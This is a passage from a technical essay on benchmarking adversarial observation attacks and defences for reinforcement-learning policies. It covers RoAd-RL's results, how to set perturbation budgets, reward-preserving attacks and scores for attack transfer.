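| LunarLander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |

Training can succeed on some runs and fail on others. On Cartpole, about 70% of DQN's training runs had average returns near 20, and about 30% had average returns near 250. An attack test therefore needs several independently trained victims, and a test of a learned attack also needs several trained adversaries.

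All attackers should be tested against the same victim agents. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed that researchers evaluated agents in very different ways even within the Atari suite. *ARB4WM*, by Zhang and colleagues, is a good example of how to compare victims under attack. They gave four agents the same size, training budget and tasks, attacked them with the same noise budgets, averaged results over 20 evaluation runs and included random noise as a baseline.

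A comparison of attacks would also need to limit both simulator steps and computation. A limit on steps alone would let an attacker do unlimited calculation on each observation, while a limit on computation alone would let an attacker practise for far more steps in a fast simulator than in a slow one.

### What 192 configurations leave untested

Most studies of attacks on policies use their own code, budgets and measures. Mohan and colleagues built RoAd-RL for this reason, and it comes closer to a shared test than most of this literature. They combined six trained policies with four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence), which makes 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, with 40 for each of the 15 combinations of five budgets and three random seeds.

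The table shows scores under the ten-step PGD attack. A score of 1 equals the policy's normal return. The defences act on each observation before it reaches the policy.

| Defence | LunarLander, DQN | LunarLander, SAC | Highway, DQN | Highway, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.590 | 0.989 | 1.004 |
| Average of last 3 observations | 0.871 | 0.752 | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Median of last 5 observations | 0.847 | 0.656 | 0.979 | 0.546 |
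| Added random noise | 0.804 | 0.556 | 0.987 | 1.003 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.429 | 0.346 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.467 | −0.846 | 0.988 | 0.302 |
| Detector | −2.019 | −0.634 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

Several defences did more harm than the attack. Across all three attacks on these four policies, adding a defence lowered the score in 60 of 72 cases, though some of the drops were tiny. With the detector, which replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted, the LunarLander DQN policy scored about −2.02 under all three attacks, so most of that loss must come from the detector.

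Rounding, used as a defence, can change an input more than the noise it is meant to remove. Four bits allow 16 values. If an input runs from −1 to 1, the values are 0.133 apart, so rounding can change it by up to 0.067, which is more than the largest attack budget of 0.05.

Averaging three observations was the best defence on LunarLander, and Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. On Highway, however, it cut the SAC policy's score by almost half, while the attack alone had no effect. Someone who chose this defence based on the LunarLander results and used it on Highway would therefore have harmed the SAC policy more than the attack did.

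These scores are also weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. RoAd-RL's attacks compute the noise from the raw observation and the policy, then pass the result to the defence. When averaging is on, the attack therefore uses the gradient at an observation that the policy never receives.

An attacker who knew about the averaging could compute the gradient through it. A change of ε in one observation moves an average of three by only ε/3, but the same change in three consecutive observations moves it by the full ε. Steady noise might therefore undo the rise from 0.590 to 0.752. To move a median of five by ε, the attacker would need to make the same change in at least three observations. A fair test would use a new attack designed for each defence, much as Go researchers trained new adversaries against each version of KataGo.

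The attacks may be weak. On the LunarLander DQN policy, PGD did less damage than the single-step FGSM: the score was 0.848 under PGD and 0.793 under FGSM. RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 by default, so an input reaches the limit of the perturbation budget only if every step pushes it in the same direction. Larger steps with clipping might have done more damage. A tester who sees this pattern should check the attack before concluding that the policy is robust.

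Mohan and colleagues also did not test random noise as an attack, although the library supports it. On LunarLander, FGSM alone left the SAC policy at 0.967, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 as a defence lowered this to 0.827. Ordinary noise may therefore damage that policy more than FGSM does.

The share of an attack's damage that random noise alone would cause also varies between tasks. In the PA-AD experiments, random noise caused about 35% as much loss as PA-AD on Hopper but only 5% as much on Ant. Without a random-noise control, a comparison of the two tasks would mix sensitivity to any disturbance with sensitivity to a well-chosen one.

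Averaging over budgets, as RoAd-RL's score does, can also hide failure. A policy whose return is unaffected up to ε = 0.025 and then falls steadily to zero at 0.05 would score 0.75, whereas the full curve would show the total loss of return at the largest budget.

### One ε for 8 inputs and 25

RoAd-RL uses the same values of ε for LunarLander, which has 8 inputs, and Highway, which has 25. The table shows what the same ε permits under each of RoAd-RL's two norms. The rows on shifts assume that the policy scores an action by a weighted sum in which every weight has size w.

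| | 8 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: largest change to one input | ε | ε |
| ℓ∞: largest shift in the action's score | 8εw | 25εw |
| ℓ2: change per input when spread evenly | 0.35ε | 0.20ε |
| ℓ2: largest shift in the action's score | 2.8εw | 5εw |

With equal weights, the attacker has more influence on Highway under both norms, yet Highway's policies lost less. A small attack budget is therefore a less likely explanation for Highway's high scores. But networks with more inputs often use smaller weights, which would reduce or remove the attacker's advantage, so the number of inputs alone can't rule that explanation out.

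The same ε can also allow physical errors of very different sizes, because inputs are scaled differently. Suppose one input gives the distance to the next car, with 1 meaning 200 meters, and another gives a car's sideways position, with 1 meaning 16 meters. An ε of 0.05 then allows an error of 10 meters along the road but only 0.8 meters across it. The smaller error might still matter more, because it might put a car in the wrong lane, while an extra 10 meters might make no difference on an empty road.

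Budgets in physical units, such as the known error of a sensor, would be easier to interpret. Images have no such error for each object, so it is more practical to follow Korkmaz and choose a perturbation length at which random noise does little harm. This makes different games easier to compare, but it also sets a smaller attack budget for a fragile victim, which could make it look as safe as a sturdy one. Publishing the return at every budget, for both the attack and random noise, would let readers make the comparison themselves.

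### Scaling noise to what leaves the task solvable

Even within one task, the same ε can have little effect in one place and determine the outcome in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose almost all its information and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge can make crossing impossible, however long the agent trains.

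They therefore limit an attack by what it leaves achievable. If Q is the best expected return from a given state and action, an attack is α-reward-preserving when

Q under this attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

Q_normal is the best return without an attack, and Q_worst is the best return under the most damaging attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20, and α = 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68. This requirement may permit strong noise on open ground but very little near the bridge.

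Nobody knows these best returns in a large task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a slowly updated copy of the policy in training. An ordinary gradient attack gives the direction of the noise. A separate network predicts the return for 40 noise sizes, each 25% smaller than the last, and the attacker finds the largest size whose predicted return is still high enough. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit, so that the network also learns about other sizes.

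The value of α also determines how cautious the trained policy is. When the estimates are close to their limits, the policy should switch to a safer route if the gain in its worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in its normal return. The gain must exceed 1.5 times the loss at α = 0.6, and about 0.43 times the loss at α = 0.3.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with noise on the observations. For a fixed policy, lowering α led to larger noise and lower returns, as intended. They then trained policies with the attacks. Policies trained with one constant size of noise did well mainly at that size. The policy trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns than policies trained with constant or uniformly random sizes, both without noise and at every noise level tested.

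Unlike ε, α has a similar meaning in any task with a return, which makes it attractive for a cross-benchmark test. Testing in one environment is not enough to show that the method works across suites. The worst-case return also has to be estimated with a particular attack, so a weak attack would change what a given α means.

If a tester adjusts the noise in each task until it removes the same share of the return, using that damage to compare the tasks' fragility would be circular. The tester could instead compare the amount of noise each task required. The definition of a reward-preserving attack also concerns what an adapted policy could earn, so a fixed victim may fail completely under such an attack.

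### Separate scores for reuse and rerunning

A score for perturbation transfer should leave out the damage that random noise would do anyway. Let J_random be the victim's return under random noise of the same size, J_reused its return under the transferred noise and J_direct its return under noise made for it. One possible score is

(J_random − J_reused) / (J_random − J_direct)

A score of 1 means the transferred noise kept all its damage beyond what random noise does, and 0 means it kept none. In *BadWAM*, noise made for the action-only model scores 0.73 against the joint model. When the attack is an opponent instead of noise, the control could be an untrained or ordinary player.

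To test method transfer, the tester instead reruns the frozen procedure on the new task and compares it with the strongest attack that specialists can build for that task with the same access, queries and computation. Replacing J_reused with the frozen procedure's result and J_direct with the specialists' result gives a score for how much performance the method loses when nobody redesigns it. The specialists' attack also serves as the security test, which allows any knowledge about the target.

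Both scores become unstable when even the direct or specialist attack does hardly more damage than random noise, as may happen on Highway. The tester should then report the returns and check that the victim's actions affect its reward. When the observations have different shapes, the tester should leave the perturbation score blank, because readers would take a zero to mean that someone had tried to reuse the noise.
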